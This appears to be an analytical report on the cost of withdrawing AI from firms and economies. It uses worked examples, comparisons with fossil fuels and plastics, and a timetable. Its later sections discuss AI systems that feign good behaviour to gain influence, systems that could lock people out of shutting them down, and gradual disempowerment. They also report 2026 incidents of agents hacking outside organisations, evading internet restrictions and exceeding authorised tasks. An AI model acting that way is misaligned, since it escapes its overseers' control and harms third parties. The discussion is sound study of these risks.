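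These losses would fall on companies such as Amazon that own the chips. The insurer rents its AI, so it has no chips to write off. Its excess exit cost comes from having two clerks where it once had ten. As with the typewriter keyboard, the skills are harder to replace than the hardware. Short-lived chips therefore make it easier for the industry to shrink, but not much easier for the insurer to manage without AI. Robbins and van Wynsberghe's warning about environmental costs "we will be locked into for decades" applies better to data-centre buildings and power stations than to chips.

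### Switching off and going back

A supplier can disable a hosted model for all its customers within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas removing petrol cars would require millions of owners to replace their vehicles. But a power company can also shut down a coal plant within hours, and the hard part is managing without the electricity. Similarly, being able to switch AI off quickly makes withdrawal easier to order but doesn't reduce the disruption it causes.

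A model can no longer be centrally controlled once people have downloaded it. *DumpsterCluster* describes a system that runs LLaMA-70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on discarded chips costing $60 each. If every AI company closed its data centres, people could still run such models on old equipment, though the service would be weaker and there would probably be too little capacity for everyone. A government that wanted to end all use of AI would have to find these computers.

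The main reason AI might be easier to give up than fossil fuels is that many people still remember how to work without it. Nobody running a factory today has powered one with a water wheel, and water wheels could not supply a modern economy anyway. Most office workers, by contrast, started their careers before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In a profession with 30-year careers and steady hiring, only about one member in eight has joined since then, though that share would reach half by late 2037. But some newer uses of AI, such as searching a huge, unsorted archive in seconds, have no human method to go back to.

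Jassy's letter says that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas electricity took 40 years to transform the economy. He sells AI services, but few would dispute that AI has spread quickly. This speed leaves lawmakers less time to act before people depend on AI. It also means that when firms first decide whether to keep their old methods, they still employ people who know how to use them.

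### Why AI may be harder to leave

For a country, giving up coal is more like changing supplier than giving up a service, because wind, nuclear or gas can supply the electricity instead. The replacement may also improve while the country waits. In the earlier example, the owner would close the coal plant without any carbon price if the cost of wind fell from 45 dollars per MWh to below 30.

An insurer that gives up AI must rely mostly on people, whose skills fade unless someone pays for regular practice. A closed power plant also needs maintenance, but clerks can retire or take other jobs. Clerks are also unlikely to become much cheaper the way wind turbines did. For some work, ordinary software may be a better replacement. The insurer could use AI now to write a program that fills in standard letters, and keep the program if it lost the AI. Such a program would help least with unusual claims,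 where the clerks' judgement matters most.

AI is also still improving. Suppose the firm that produced 100 without AI and 130 with it can now produce 160 with a better model, and would still fall to 85 if it lost AI. Its forgone benefit has doubled from 30 to 60, while its excess exit cost is still 15. Before the improvement, the firm was locked in if AI had a drawback that cost between 30 and 45 a year. Now the range is 60 to 75. The better model makes the firm willing to put up with worse drawbacks, but it doesn't widen the range. It may also lead the firm to cut more staff, which would.

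A firm that gives up either fossil fuels or AI can lose business to rivals that keep using them. A steelmaker that pays for cleaner production, for example, can lose customers to one abroad that does not. Governments can partly remedy this by estimating the emissions from making a tonne of steel and charging for them at the border, as the European Union has begun to do. Charging for AI use at the border would be much harder, because an engineering design or a legal opinion looks much the same whether or not AI helped to write it. The steelmaker's disadvantage also shrinks as clean energy gets cheaper, whereas a firm that gave up AI would fall further behind rivals that kept it each time AI improved.

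### Gas plants for data centres

AI also adds to carbon lock-in directly, because data centres need electricity around the clock and many developers do not want to wait for a grid connection. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) counts 189 gigawatts (GW) of American gas plants planned mainly to supply data centres, up from 97 GW at the end of 2025, according to Down To Earth (2026). A gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes. Fortune reports that two sites in west Texas, one for Amazon and one for Microsoft, could together generate more than 10 GW.

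Much of this capacity may never be built. Only 16.9 of the 189 GW was under construction in mid-2026, and more than half of the data-centre projects had not named a maker for their turbines or engines. Michael Thomas of the research firm Cleanview says that about 30% of proposed American gas projects have historically reached operation, and he expects 20% to 25% this time (Axios, *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe*, 2026). The IEA projects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Rives and Dlin (2026) report that planning for new American fossil-fuel plants of all kinds slowed in the second quarter of 2026, after two years of rapid growth.

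We can roughly estimate how much CO2 the plants could commit the world to by assuming that they last 30 years, run at 60% of capacity on average and emit 0.4 tonnes per MWh.

| Capacity built for data centres | CO2 per year (million tonnes) | CO2 over 30 years (Gt) |
|---|---|---|
| 16.9 GW, under construction in mid-2026 | 36 | 1.1 |
| 47 GW, a quarter of the plans | 99 | 3.0 |
| 189 GW, all of the plans | 397 | 11.9 |

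If a quarter of the plants go ahead, they would use up less than 2% of the 170 Gt of CO2 the world can still emit for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, and if all of them do, they would use up 7%. The emission rate behind these figures may be too low, because nearly half of the proposed capacity consists of engines and simpler turbines that burn more gas per MWh. But the totals overstate what AI adds, since without these plants many of the data centres would draw power from a grid that also burns fossil fuels. The IEA expects emissions from all data centres to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of the world's emissions from electricity generation.

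The plants could matter for longer than those percentages suggest, because giving up AI would not automatically undo the carbon lock-in it had caused. A gas plant that runs for 30 years would last as long as five generations of six-year chips. If its data centre closed after ten years, the owner would have a plant with 20 years left and a strong reason to find another customer. A plant connected to the grid could sell its power there, displacing coal if the grid still had any and otherwise perhaps wind. A plant without a connection might have to close, so its owner has a strong interest in keeping the data centre open.

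The fossil fuel industry also uses AI. One of Schön and colleagues' interviewees described oil and gas companies using it for everything from exploration to leak detection, while data centres become major buyers of their gas. Another part of the assessment compares AI with fracking, which opened up reserves that companies could not previously reach. But technology companies account for around 40% of corporate long-term power contracts, according to Gabbatiss, and have supported new kinds of nuclear and geothermal plant. If those plants succeed, demand for AI could eventually make it easier to give up fossil fuels.

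### The comparison with plastics

Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* compares AI with plastics instead. Plastics began in the late 1860s as a replacement for ivory in billiard balls, then spread into packaging, medicine, clothing and toys. Scientists noticed plastic debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972 and have since found particles in human blood, but by then nobody could live entirely without plastic.

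AI resembles plastics more than fossil fuels in how it spreads through thousands of unrelated products, often without anyone choosing it. Drivers know that their cars burn petrol. According to Just Security, however, Google puts AI features in its search engine that users cannot remove, and almost 65% of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI, which makes it harder to give up. Carbon is also easier for governments to regulate, because every tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it comes from and one tax can cover most uses. The benefits of plastics and AI, and the substitutes for them, vary widely between uses, such as a plastic syringe and a plastic toy, or an AI system that reads medical scans and one inside a toothbrush.

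The comparison with plastic probably exaggerates how permanent AI's effects would be. Plastic stays in the sea long after factories stop making it, whereas people who stop using AI can start practising their skills again. But plastic is also an example of giving up a technology one use at a time. In 2015 the United States banned plastic microbeads from products such as face scrubs, whose makers could use salt or ground nutshells instead, but it did not ban plastic syringes. Governments could similarly ban AI from toothbrushes and toys, since few people would need to relearn anything.

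## How soon would withdrawing AI become prohibitively costly?

Any estimate of when withdrawing AI becomes prohibitively costly has to specify who is giving it up, for which tasks, with how much notice, and how large a loss they would accept. A country could ban AI in toothbrushes tomorrow with little disruption, but an insurer that had kept only two clerks after adopting AI would be in trouble within days of losing it.

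Withdrawal is prohibitively costly, as we use the term, when the excess exit cost is more than the people bearing it would accept. People deciding whether to withdraw would also consider the forgone benefit, so they may refuse sooner than this definition implies.

### How much loss do people accept?

Countries have accepted losses of very different sizes for different reasons. Germany's GDP in 2022 fell about two percentage points short of the government's forecast after Russia cut off its gas, but Germany kept supporting Ukraine. The economist Charles Jones calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that the United States in effect spent about 4% of its GDP on fighting Covid-19, because people worked and bought less, when the risk of death was around 0.3%. During the Second World War, the United States devoted more than a third of its GDP to the military.

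Jones also estimates how much it is worth paying to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, he thinks spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Unlike the Covid figure, this estimate concerns what people should accept rather than what they have accepted. For a country with a serious reason to give up AI, 4% of one year's output is a reasonable ceiling on the cost, though voters might refuse even that for a lesser reason.

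The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises British banks and insurers. Its *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021) already requires each firm to set its own "impact tolerance" for its important services, meaning the "maximum tolerable level of disruption", measured at least partly in time. Suppose the insurer decides that no claimant should wait more than five working days for a letter. If it lost its AI overnight, its two clerks would be 320 letters behind after two days. That is eight days' work for them, so the insurer would break its own limit on the second day.

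Some damage can also go undetected when a service stays within its time limit. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a lending model whose decisions get steadily worse, but the bank records no disruption because the model still answers every application promptly. The same could happen with a manual fallback if hurried clerks met the deadline but made more mistakes.

Small firms often have less time to adjust than a regulator would allow. In 2016 the JPMorgan Chase Institute found that the median American small business held enough cash to cover 27 days of normal outgoings. A firm with so little cash could fail during a long recovery after losing AI, even if its output would eventually have returned to its old level.

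### A firm after one, three and five years of AI

Suppose a firm gradually cuts staff after it adopts AI, and those who stay get out of practice. Its capacity without AI is the share of staff it still has multiplied by the share of skill they still have. With invented numbers, if the firm has 80% of its staff after three years and they have 85% of their skill, it could produce 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%, of what it could before it adopted AI.

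| Years with AI | Staff cut | Skill lost | Capacity without AI | Years to recover | Total loss, in years of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 20% | 15% | 68% | 3 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 35% | 25% | 49% | 5 | 1.28 |

If the firm loses AI overnight and recovers at a steady rate, the total loss is half the initial shortfall times the recovery time. After three years with AI, the initial shortfall is 0.32 of annual output and recovery takes three years, so the firm loses 0.48 years of output. Between the first and fifth years, the shortfall and the recovery time each grow about fivefold, so the total loss grows about 26-fold. A manager who looked only at how much the firm could produce without AI would underestimate how quickly the total loss from giving it up was growing.

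Recovery takes longer if the firm withdraws AI in a later year, because it has fewer experienced people to call on. After one year, it could contact employees who left a few months earlier. After five, many former employees would have retired or changed careers, and the firm would have to train beginners with few experienced staff to teach them.

The assumed staff cuts are plausible because ordinary turnover could shrink a team that much within three years if the firm stopped hiring. The assumed loss of skill is harder to defend because the studies of experienced doctors had mixed results.

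| Total loss, in years of output | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.05 | 0.48 | 1.28 |
| Staff cuts but no loss of skill | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Loss of skill but no staff cuts | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Recovery always takes one year | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| One year's notice | 0 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Two years' notice | 0 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

Recovery time makes the biggest difference after five years, but the shape of the recovery also matters. If the firm closed half of the remaining gap each year instead of recovering steadily, the loss after five years with AI would be 0.74 years of output.

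The notice rows assume that the firm starts rehiring and retraining as soon as it gets notice, while the AI is still working. With a recovery time of *R* years and *N* years' notice, the loss shrinks to (1 − *N*/*R*)² of what it would be without notice, the same formula as for power plants. A firm that just hopes for a reprieve during the notice period, as some Pentagon staff did, loses as much as it would have without notice.

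Lost output overstates the loss to the firm's owners, because a firm with fewer staff also pays less in wages. Suppose wages are normally 60% of the value of output, profit is 10%, and other costs stay the same. An overnight withdrawal would then cost about a third of a year's profit after one year of using AI, three years' profit after three, and more than seven years' profit after five. Owners willing to lose one year's profit would find withdrawal prohibitive from late in the second year. Two years' notice would roughly halve the loss for a firm that had used AI for five years, even counting the wages of people rehired while the AI was still doing their work.

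### From one firm to a whole economy

A country would reach the 4% ceiling only if firms like this one produced enough of its output. If they all lost AI overnight after using it for one year, they would have to account for about 82% of national output to reduce it by 4% over the following year. The required share would be about 15% after three years of use and about 9% after five.

These shares don't count what the firm's former staff may be producing elsewhere. After five years the firm's shortfall is 51% of its old output, but 35 points of that come from staff who have left. If they have equally productive jobs, the country loses only the other 16 points, and such firms would have to account for about 27% of the country's output to reach the ceiling. But if every firm tried to rehire at once, there would be too few experienced people, and recovery would take longer. If it took eight years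 instead of five, the firm's own loss would rise from 1.28 to about 2.05 years of output.

Losses can also spread to firms that never used AI, as when a builder waits for an insurer to approve a claim. Economists trace these losses through supply chains with input-output models, which record how much each industry buys from the others. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) compares three such models on large American power cuts, including the Texas blackouts of 2021. Similar models could estimate the cost of withdrawing AI, but the simplest ones assume that industries need their inputs in fixed proportions. That assumption led to the most pessimistic forecasts of how Germany would fare without Russian gas.

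The American economy is probably well below the ceiling. Only about 2% of firms that use AI say it has reduced their employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and most American firms do not use AI. Even if the firms that cut jobs produced 2% of national output and had all gone as far as the invented firm had after five years, losing AI overnight would reduce national output by less than 1% in the first year. This estimate is rough because the survey misses firms that used AI to grow without hiring.

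### Reasons to expect it soon

The firm in the worked example took five years to lose half its capacity, and real firms could move faster as AI improves. A better model lets a firm hand over work that staff previously had to check or finish, so it needs fewer staff. The sudden growth of customer support in Ramp's spending data suggests how quickly this can happen. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas had expected gains from AI to reach national statistics soon, and in March 2026 he wrote that the latest figures were beginning to show them. Larger gains would give more firms a reason to reorganise.

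AI-written code could make withdrawal more expensive even at firms that keep all their engineers. Suppose a firm replaces a fifth of its code each year, choosing the parts at random. After five years, about 20% of its code will be AI-written if AI writes 30% of the new code, and about 54% if AI writes 80%. The cost of withdrawal would then depend on how often the AI-written code needed changing.

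Firms may also build AI into their work before anyone has planned how to work without it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, reports that businesses stopped mid-task when a US government order abruptly cut off their access to frontier models in June 2026. They could switch to other models, so the episode is evidence of how quickly firms come to rely on a model in their daily work, but little evidence of how well they could work without any AI.

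### Reasons to expect it later

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI will change society slowly even if the technology improves quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they divide the process into four stages: developers build a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the last two. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

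Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because making a tool available to millions of people does not mean that they use it for much. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, but they say it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. They also cite surveys in which most doctors said they used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

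This argument is stronger for excess exit cost than for usage. The firm in the worked example gets into trouble by cutting staff and reorganising, which belong to the slowest stage. But one of their examples shows that a barrier to use can fall quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. In 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT pick the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. An employer can similarly change its staff's habits by putting AI into the software they already use.

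Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Many more people have tried AI since they wrote. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of American adults used generative AI in May 2026, though only a quarter of users did so every day.

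The effects on pay and jobs have been modest so far. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI and found in 2025 that chatbots had not noticeably changed their earnings or hours. A New York Fed study from May 2026, summarised in Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms* (2026), found little evidence that AI had reduced job advertisements in exposed occupations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence of economy-wide gains as early and mixed. If employers were replacing teams on a large scale, these studies should have found larger effects, although the Danish results predate the AI agents that firms now use.

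Old methods still exist for now, and most firms that use AI use it only to assist with tasks. Many of them could go back to those methods with little more than practice and patience.

People may turn against AI before they come to depend on it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises predictions of gradually increasing dependence for leaving out protest and organised opposition, which could slow or reverse adoption. He argues mainly from historical parallels and does not estimate how likely a reversal is. A backlash would preserve less capacity to work without AI if it came after firms had let their experienced staff go.

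### What would users want in return for giving up AI?

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a March 2026 survey of about 1,900 American consumers who use AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked them whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how much users would need to be paid to give up the tools.

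Half of the survey respondents would have given up AI for about $11. The average was $124.50 because a minority wanted far more. In July 2025 the median had been about $3 and the average $98, and in a smaller survey in December 2024 the median was 52 cents. The median for regular users was about $37 higher than for infrequent users.

The average multiplied by the number of users is $172 billion a year. An update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, raised the total to $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the latest growth came from new users. The total is about 0.6% of American GDP, which was nearly $32 trillion in early 2026 according to figures quoted in *Portents Of Doom* (2026).

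These amounts mix forgone benefit with excess exit cost. One person may want $11 because AI is convenient, and another because they can no longer write a difficult letter themselves. The answers are also hypothetical and omit most of what employers would lose. People can put off some tasks for a month, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people might want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year.

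About 12% of users refused even $500 to give up AI, and the calculation counts them as accepting that amount. If they wanted $2,000 on average, the overall average would rise from $124.50 to about $305 and the annual total from $172 billion to roughly $420 billion. People who are truly dependent on AI are probably concentrated in this group, about which the survey provides the least information.

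### Outages and pauses

Estimates of the cost of outages cover much shorter losses. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which assesses the damage from cyber incidents in Britain, warned that a cloud computing failure there could cost over £1 billion, and Insurance Day's *UK cloud service outage event loss could reach £1.7bn* gives the upper figure. Even £1.7 billion is less than 0.1% of Britain's annual output. This figure is a poor guide to the cost of permanently withdrawing AI, because a cloud failure would stop many services that do not use AI, and most AI users could wait for it to end.

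Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, as *The coverage gap* reports. But they cannot price a fault in a widely used AI model that would lead thousands of firms to claim at once. Insurance against a sudden loss of AI would have the same problem, since an insurer could not spread the risk if all its customers lost the same model.

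Studies of an AI pause measure the cost of halting development rather than withdrawing AI, because people would keep using existing models. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, an investor's model from 2026, assumes a two-year international halt to most frontier training from 2028. In its central case, the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls by 27.8% at once and is still down 17.6% a year later. AI developers immediately lose about 69% of their value. Companies outside AI lose 12% but regain nearly all of it within a year.

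Most of that fall reflects profits investors had expected from future AI, so it is closer to a forgone benefit than to an excess exit cost. In the model, investors expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040 if there is no pause. Investors with more ordinary expectations would lose much less from a pause.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) measures a pause by the research capacity a developer gives up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that, under its baseline assumptions, a leading developer could pause alone for about 12 months before a rival overtook it. Both papers concern the race to build AI, and their results cannot be used to calculate what the insurer would lose by giving up AI.

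Some politicians and investors worry that an economy would shrink without spending on data centres. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to American growth in 2025, whereas economists at Goldman Sachs argued that equipment imports cancelled out the contribution. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, objects to simply subtracting this spending from GDP, since the workers and money now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. But moving them would take time, and a sudden stop could cause a recession in the meantime.

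There seems to be no published estimate of what it would cost to withdraw AI from a whole economy. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates how much AI the United States produces, but not how much customers would lose without it. The benefit they would forgo is even less certain. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade that range from 0.1% to 30%.

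### A rough timetable

The dates in the table are a judgement about when withdrawing from all AI would become prohibitively costly, based on the worked example of the firm and the evidence above. They could easily be off by several years.

| Who gives up AI | Overnight | With two years' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Most individuals | Not in the next few years | Not in the next few years |
| People who rely on AI daily for work or company | Already, for some | Unclear |
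| Firms that use AI only to assist with separate tasks | Not in the next few years | Not in the next few years |
| Firms and public offices that have replaced most of a team | Already, where the work cannot wait | Around 2030, if they keep cutting staff |
| Software firms built around AI-written code | Probably already, for some | Around 2030, for some |
| A whole advanced economy | Probably not before 2030 | Probably not before the mid-2030s |

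Armed forces are left out because their excess exit cost is unknown. The Pentagon's seven-month removal of Claude does not help to estimate it, because the Pentagon was mainly changing suppliers. Whatever the cost, armed forces might refuse to give up AI for fear of an enemy that still had it.

The two dates for a whole economy assume that firms producing at least a tenth of its output, and perhaps a quarter, will eventually cut their staff as deeply as the firm in the worked example. If most of these firms keep using AI only as an assistant, the economy may never reach the ceiling. If AI agents replace whole departments over the next two years, the overnight date could come before 2030. Taken literally, the Park model implies an even earlier date, but its threshold is too uncertain to set one.

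Better data would narrow these ranges. The Census Bureau could ask firms what share of their normal work they could still do after a week without AI, and some firms could check their answers with a drill. If firms producing a tenth of national output reported a low share, the estimated date for an overnight withdrawal would move earlier. Software firms could time their engineers repairing AI-written programs without AI. Economists could offer consumers more than $500 to give up AI, ask about a year as well as a month, and test whether the people who refused could still do the tasks themselves.

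Recovery time is the most valuable thing to measure, because it changes the loss for the firm in the example more than any other assumption and nobody has observed it for AI. When a firm gives up AI for good, researchers could record its monthly output until it returned to the old level. If recovery usually took one year instead of five, even a firm that had lost half its capacity would lose only about three months' output in total.

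## Would dependence stop people from shutting off a dangerous system?

The difficulty of giving up AI matters most if an AI system turns out to be dangerous. Several writers have argued that people would keep such a system running because they had come to depend on it. In their argument, a society first hands essential work to an AI system. Evidence of danger then appears, but it is uncertain and disputed. Switching the system off would do certain and immediate harm, so the people with the power to do it wait, and the danger grows.

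Dependence changes when it makes sense for a firm to switch off its AI. The firm in the example produced 100 a year before adopting AI, produces 130 with it, and would produce 85 just after losing it. Suppose its AI may have a fault that would do 300 worth of damage within a year, and switching the AI off for that year would prevent the damage. If the firm had kept its fallback capacity, its output would fall only from 130 to 100. Losing that 30 is worthwhile if the fault is more than 10% likely (30/300).

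| The firm | Loss from stopping | Damage it would bear | Worth stopping if the fault is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has kept its fallback capacity | 30 | 300 | 10% |
| Has cut its staff | 45 | 300 | 15% |
| Has cut its staff, and others would bear two thirds of the damage | 45 | 100 | 45% |

If the evidence put the probability that the fault was real at 12%, only the first firm would stop. Continuing would be sensible for the second firm, given the position it had put itself in, but the third would be ignoring most of the harm. A short stop is much easier to justify. A month without AI would cost the second firm 3.75, so if tests during that month could show whether the fault was real, stopping would be worthwhile at a probability of only about 1.4%.

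The same arithmetic weakens the argument when the danger is extreme. If the possible damage were 3,000, the second firm should stop once the probability of that damage reached 1.5%. By Charles Jones's figures, described earlier, Americans should be willing to pay more than a year's output per head to remove a 1% risk of death. A society that believed it faced even a small risk of extinction would have good reason to stop, almost regardless of the expense. Dependence could still prevent it from stopping if people doubted the evidence, if those in charge would bear little of the harm, or if nobody could stop the system any more.

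### A fear from the age of steam

The argument predates computers. It appears in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which imagines a country that destroyed most of its machines after a professor warned that they would replace the human race. The professor's treatise says that humanity would die out in six weeks without machines, but only in the extreme case where people lost every tool, all their clothing and all machine-made food, along with any knowledge of how to make more. He concluded that people could not destroy every machine but should destroy as many as they could do without.

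His remarks on steam are closer to the modern argument. In *The Machines*, the chapter that ends the treatise, he says that suddenly withdrawing steam power would not return people to the life they had before it. The population had grown because of steam, so losing it would be like doubling the number of people without any more food, and would leave them worse off than before they adopted it. He thought people had to choose between suffering now and letting machines gradually overtake them, and he complained that many seemed content to be overtaken.

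Butler also points out that a train driver can stop the engine whenever he pleases, but chooses to only where other people have told him to or when something blocks the line. Butler was joking about free will, but the description also fits an official who has the authority to switch off an AI system and strong reasons to leave it running.

In the novel, people do stop the machines. After haggling over the cutoff, they destroy every machine that has been in use for less than 271 years, and they fight a civil war that is said to have halved the population. Butler saw that how much people lose by giving up a technology depends on how they have changed since adopting it, though his satire is not evidence of what a real country would do.

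### When the warning is unclear

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in *What failure looks like* (2019) that people might never agree that it was time to stop. He expects AI to be best at achieving goals that are easy to measure. A police force might use it to reduce reported crime and end up suppressing complaints instead of preventing crime. People really would get richer for a while, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

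In the second half of the essay, some AI systems seek influence for themselves and behave well at first because being useful is the best way to gain it. Occasional failures would alert people to the risk, but reducing it would be expensive, so they might wait for an unmistakable warning. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them enough to act. Eventually so much would depend on automation that society could not recover if many systems failed together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. He thinks only a large, deliberate effort to reduce dependence could protect people from such a failure, and that this effort might be very expensive.

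In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano separated two reasons why people might be unable to take work back from AI. They might have no other way to do the work, or the AI systems might be able to stop them. Having a fallback helps only with the first. A hospital with trained staff and paper records can manage without its AI, but the records would be little help against a system that could lock the staff out of the building. The second problem could arise even if nobody depended on AI.

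Christiano describes a possible future and acknowledges that any precise picture of a catastrophe is unlikely to come true. He adds to Butler's argument mainly by explaining why sensible people might see the evidence and still disagree about it.

### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever sought power. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they expect competition to push humans out of decisions. They also argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions need them.

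In the United States, wages account for about 60% of GDP and consumer spending for about 70%. Workers can go on strike, customers can shop elsewhere, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, a strike would no longer stop production. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be less responsive to its citizens, as some governments funded by oil revenue are. By the time voters wanted a dangerous system switched off, they might no longer have the power to force it.

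Attempts to protect people who lose their jobs could make them even more dependent on AI. If a government taxed AI companies to pay an income to everyone who had lost a job, a shutdown would be harder because it would cut off the money for those incomes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this arrangement would also give the state power over its citizens. They expect the ability to fall back on human workers to shrink early, since few people will train for work they expect AI to take over.

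Most of this depends on AI replacing human labour on a scale that employment figures do not yet show. The comparison with oil also has exceptions. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive such a change if they are strong beforehand. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of influence as effectively irreversible, but they reason from incentives and historical examples and do not estimate how likely it is.

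### What an off switch needs

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an off switch is enough only if people notice the danger in time, can find the machines responsible, and can stop them without causing something worse. Dependence affects the third condition, because an organisation with no workable alternative to a system may be unable to use its formal authority to stop it.

Even a successful shutdown may come too late to prevent some harm. If a medical AI had sent thousands of wrong prescriptions to pharmacies, switching it off would not recall them. Other programs might also keep acting on its earlier output. The paper points out that automatic limits can help because they can cut a system off before anyone understands what has gone wrong.

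The paper's main remedy for dependence is fallback capacity, which would move a firm from the second row of the table to the first. The fallback has to be independent of whatever has failed, and extra copies of a dangerous system make it harder to shut down. The paper lists these factors without measuring any of them, so a hospital or a power company cannot use the list to determine whether its own off switch would work.

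### Could people switch to another system?

One objection is that people may depend on AI in general without depending on any particular system. If one model proves dangerous, they can use another. In the earlier example, changing AI supplier would cost the firm only 2, so replacing a suspect model would be worthwhile if the chance of a fault were above 0.7% (2/300). If the firm had to give up AI altogether, the chance would have to be above 15%.

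Users can also go back to an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, and found that it had started to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. Within days the company restored the previous version. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, but hardly any could have come to rely on an update a few days old.

Switching to an older version or a rival model doesn't help if that model has the same fault. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Customers worried about that behaviour could not have been sure of avoiding it by switching between the two companies.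 If a firm has reorganised its work around a newer version, the older one may also be too weak to do that work.

The objection is therefore strong when the danger comes from a defect in a single model, but much weaker when it comes from how companies train all advanced models or from how much work those models have taken over.

### Do institutions adapt in time?

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that would deepen people's dependence on AI but hardly any that would limit it. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, so the same failure need not happen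 everywhere. Predicting a disaster can even prevent it by alarming people into action.

Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments could hold AI in check and give reasons why this might backfire. They say much less about protest. But the Luddites are a weak example for Jedlička to use, since he accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. He also expects people who earn their living from AI to form a powerful group that defends it, and he warns against assuming that societies will escape this time because they have escaped before. His examples make it seem unlikely that people would quietly accept a dangerous system, but they do not show that its opponents would win.

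Aviation is a closer test because regulators can ground an aircraft that airlines rely on. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days, and US airlines could not carry passengers on it for about 20 months. Airlines had fewer than 400 of these planes and could use other types, although they had to cancel many flights.

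Japan gave up a more essential technology, nuclear power, which supplied more than a quarter of its electricity before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. By May 2012 it had shut down every reactor. To compensate, it burned more imported gas and oil and used less electricity. Dependence did not prevent either shutdown, but both followed a disaster and relied on substitutes.

Grey and Segerie point out that nobody could learn from a catastrophe that permanently disempowered or killed everyone. Aviation regulators could learn from the first crash, but did not act until the second. An institution that acts only after a disaster may cope well with dangers that cause small disasters first.

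### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, which METR found involved about 700 agents, OpenAI paused some of its training. Anthropic also paused some tests and training. In September OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got round its internet restrictions, then announced a much wider pause. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

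| What the company stopped | For how long | Were customers already using it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | No |
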